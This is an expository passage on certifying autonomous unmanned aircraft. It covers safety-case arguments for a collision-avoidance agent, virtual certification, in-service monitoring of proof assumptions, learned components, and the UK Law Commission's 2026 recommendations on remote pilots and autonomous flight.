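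An argument of this kind would give the Liverpool results a definite place. For the head-on encounter, it might begin like this:

- **Main claim:** the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from an intruder that approaches head-on and flies straight.
- **Sensor:** it reports the intruder at 16,700 feet or more. The evidence would come from sensor trials.
- **Executive:** it orders the turn within a fixed time. The evidence would come from a real-time model checker.
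- **Turn:** once ordered, it keeps the two aircraft far enough apart. The evidence would come from simulation and flight tests.

Writing the claims side by side shows that they depend on each other. On the estimates given earlier, the simulated aircraft could wait about ten seconds before turning if the sensor detected the intruder at 20,000 feet. If the sensor detected it at 16,700 feet, the margin would be only 135 feet and each second of delay would reduce it by about 31 feet, so the Executive would have to order the turn within about four seconds. One team could correctly verify the ten-second limit and another could correctly accept the shorter sensor range, and the aircraft could still be unsafe.

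In a safety case, a clear diagram can make a poor argument look complete, and reviewers may accept a claim because a formal proof appears somewhere in its support. Denney and colleagues looked for ways to measure how much of the system an argument covers, how well people can understand it and how much confidence it deserves. Such measures can help a reviewer find weak points, but someone still has to judge whether the argument includes the right hazards.

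The Liverpool engineers, Patchett and colleagues, had a similar plan for combining evidence, which they called *virtual certification*. It began with formal verification of the decision-making software. Engineers would then connect that software to simple models of the aircraft and run it through many different situations, to estimate how often it fails and find the situations it handles poorly. They would refine the results with more detailed models and use real-time simulation to demonstrate the important results to the regulator.

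Patchett and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever certify an unmanned aircraft on virtual evidence alone. They expected the virtual results to guide flight tests towards riskier or more uncertain conditions. In this plan, the proof comes early, to remove faults in the agent's logic before anyone pays for flying time. Later stages test the assumptions behind the proof.

The paper also describes how aircraft designers avoid relying on a single component by building the same function more than once in different ways. A manufacturer could apply this to the Executive by adding a separate collision avoidance unit that can override it. The proof about the Executive would then matter less to the safety of the whole aircraft. But the manufacturer would have to show that the two units do not share a fault, as they would if both depended on the same sensor.

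### Checks that continue in service

A certificate describes an aircraft as it was when the regulator examined it, but sensors wear, parts fail and traffic changes. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, the Liverpool group later proposed that an autonomous system should continue part of the work of certification while it operates. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, including Webster, Jump and Patchett from the aircraft project, wrote the paper with engineers from Heriot-Watt University.

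Such a scheme could monitor the assumptions behind a proof. Suppose that in service the sensor starts to report aircraft only at a range of 12,000 feet, when the explicit model covered nothing below 16,700. The proof would no longer apply to the aircraft, even though the agent's program had not changed. An on-board monitor could detect that the range had fallen below the verified one and restrict the aircraft to flights that do not depend on the verified range.

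Monitoring works only for assumptions whose failure the aircraft can observe. If a sensor detects traffic late, the aircraft can record the distance, but it has no record of traffic that the sensor misses altogether. The term "self-certifying" could also mislead, because certification normally depends on a regulator independent of the manufacturer. A regulator would presumably have to approve the monitor, its limits and its response to a failed check before the aircraft flew, so the aircraft would be applying rules that someone else had accepted.

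In 2021 Michael Fisher and colleagues published a broader framework for certifying autonomous systems. They divided such a system into three layers, each needing its own kind of evidence. The lowest layer handles reactions, such as keeping an aircraft level. The middle layer follows explicit rules, and the highest applies general principles when the rules conflict or do not cover the situation.

The Liverpool software fits this scheme well. The flight control system belongs to the lowest layer, where a regulator could use control engineering. The Executive's treatment of the Rules of the Air belongs to the middle layer, where the regulator could use model checking against published law. The Ethan prototype's ranking of ethical concerns belongs to the highest layer, where the regulator could combine model checking with public discussion.

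Even with the work divided this way, the interaction between the layers still needs to be examined. For example, the group's Java model and the flight simulator differed by 309 feet, although the agent made the right decision in both and the flight control system behaved normally. Certifying each layer separately would not have exposed the difference, because it concerned how quickly the flight control system could carry out the agent's decision.

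### Written plans and learned behaviour

Many recent autonomous systems contain components that developers train on data instead of writing by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been developing guidance for these components since 2021. The 2024 edition covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more independent systems for later. The guidance gives much attention to the training data and the learning process, because nobody can verify a trained network by reading it.

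A Gwendolen agent is easier to examine than a neural network because an engineer can ask which requirement each plan serves. DO-178C requires every piece of code to trace to a requirement, which makes sense for such a program. A neural network's behaviour is produced by many numbers together, and usually no group of them corresponds to the head-on rule.

The beliefs also matter because a formula can refer to them by name. A trained network may respond to approaching aircraft without containing anything that an engineer can identify as a belief about them. Researchers can prove some properties of networks, typically that certain ranges of input always lead to acceptable outputs. This works best when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities, such as distance and speed. It is much harder to specify which possible camera images show an aircraft approaching head-on.

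The advantage of a written agent also does not extend to its inputs. If a trained network processes the camera image and its output determines whether the agent believes an aircraft is approaching, the proof about the agent still holds and the agent's plans could remain as readable as before, but a manufacturer would need different evidence that the belief is true. The truth of that belief is the third claim in the chain, and perception is the most likely place for a learned component in an aircraft of this design.

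### British regulation in 2026

Britain still has no technical standard against which a manufacturer could certify an unmanned aircraft, according to *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission's summary of its final report. The Commission reviews the law of England and Wales, and the Department for Transport and the CAA had asked it to find legal obstacles to the safe use of highly automated aircraft. It consulted the public in February 2024 and April 2025. The summary gives both 14 April and 20 May 2026 as the publication date of the Commission's conclusions.

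The existing regulation refers manufacturers to the "applicable" parts of three sets of airworthiness requirements, but nobody has established which parts apply. The Law Commission concludes that a UAS cannot be certified for initial airworthiness. It also points to risks that the older standards were not written for, such as damage on the ground from low-flying aircraft.

The position should change soon, because an amendment to the international airworthiness standards (Amendment 108 to Annex 8) deals specifically with remotely piloted aircraft and should apply from 26 November 2026. The Law Commission understands that Britain intends to adopt it. The Commission expects the change to allow a single certificate for a new aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board, and to provide a basis for certifying ground stations separately. It therefore recommends no further law reform on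 this point.

None of the work described here reports that any regulator has accepted a proof about a BDI agent's decisions. Britain currently has no route to certifying an unmanned aircraft, so a manufacturer has no certification case to which it could add such a proof. A proof might be useful sooner in the "specific" category of operations, where the CAA authorises particular flights after considering their risks and the operator's precautions. The CAA's guidance on unmanned aircraft, CAP 722, is still the natural starting point for an operator, as it was for the Liverpool group.

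The Law Commission kept a strict definition of autonomy, under which a flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Someone who watches an aircraft fly itself, and could change its course at any time, is legally its remote pilot. The Liverpool aircraft would therefore be remotely piloted for as long as its pilot could override the Executive, even if the Executive made every decision during the flight.

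This helps explain why the Law Commission found the present rules of the air adequate in the short term. It expects the first flights to have a remote pilot, so the rules will still apply to a person. It recommends amending the law so that references to a "pilot" or "pilot-in-command" include the remote pilot, both in the Air Navigation Order and where SERA applies to unmanned aircraft. This would make it clear that the remote pilot can depart from a rule for safety. Terms that are hard to formalise, such as "danger of collision", would stay unchanged, because a human pilot can interpret them.

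Loss of the radio link is harder to fit into this scheme. The regulation on unmanned operations does not mention flights that switch between remotely piloted and autonomous phases, and the Law Commission found too little information to recommend permitting them in general. If the government permits them, the Commission recommends that the law set the conditions for a transfer and make clear who is responsible before, during and after it. A proof about the agent could support a case for allowing such transfers, because it concerns what the aircraft will do when nobody can correct the aircraft's actions.

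The Law Commission also considered one pilot overseeing several aircraft at once, and recommends that the law say plainly that this is possible if the CAA authorises it. The pilot would have less attention for each aircraft. An override that the pilot has no time to use offers little protection, so evidence about the software would matter more, even though the law would still regard every flight as remotely piloted.

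The Law Commission expects flights with no remote pilot in the longer term. For these, it recommends moving some of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator, usually a company. It found too many unknowns to allocate the rest, so it compared several possible models. How the law allocates these responsibilities will affect what a verifier has to prove, because a formula that includes SERA's safety exception must specify whose judgement counts. If the operator gets the power to decide on exceptions, it might have to approve the agent's exceptions before the flight, much as Dennis and colleagues ranked the ethical concerns in Ethan in advance.
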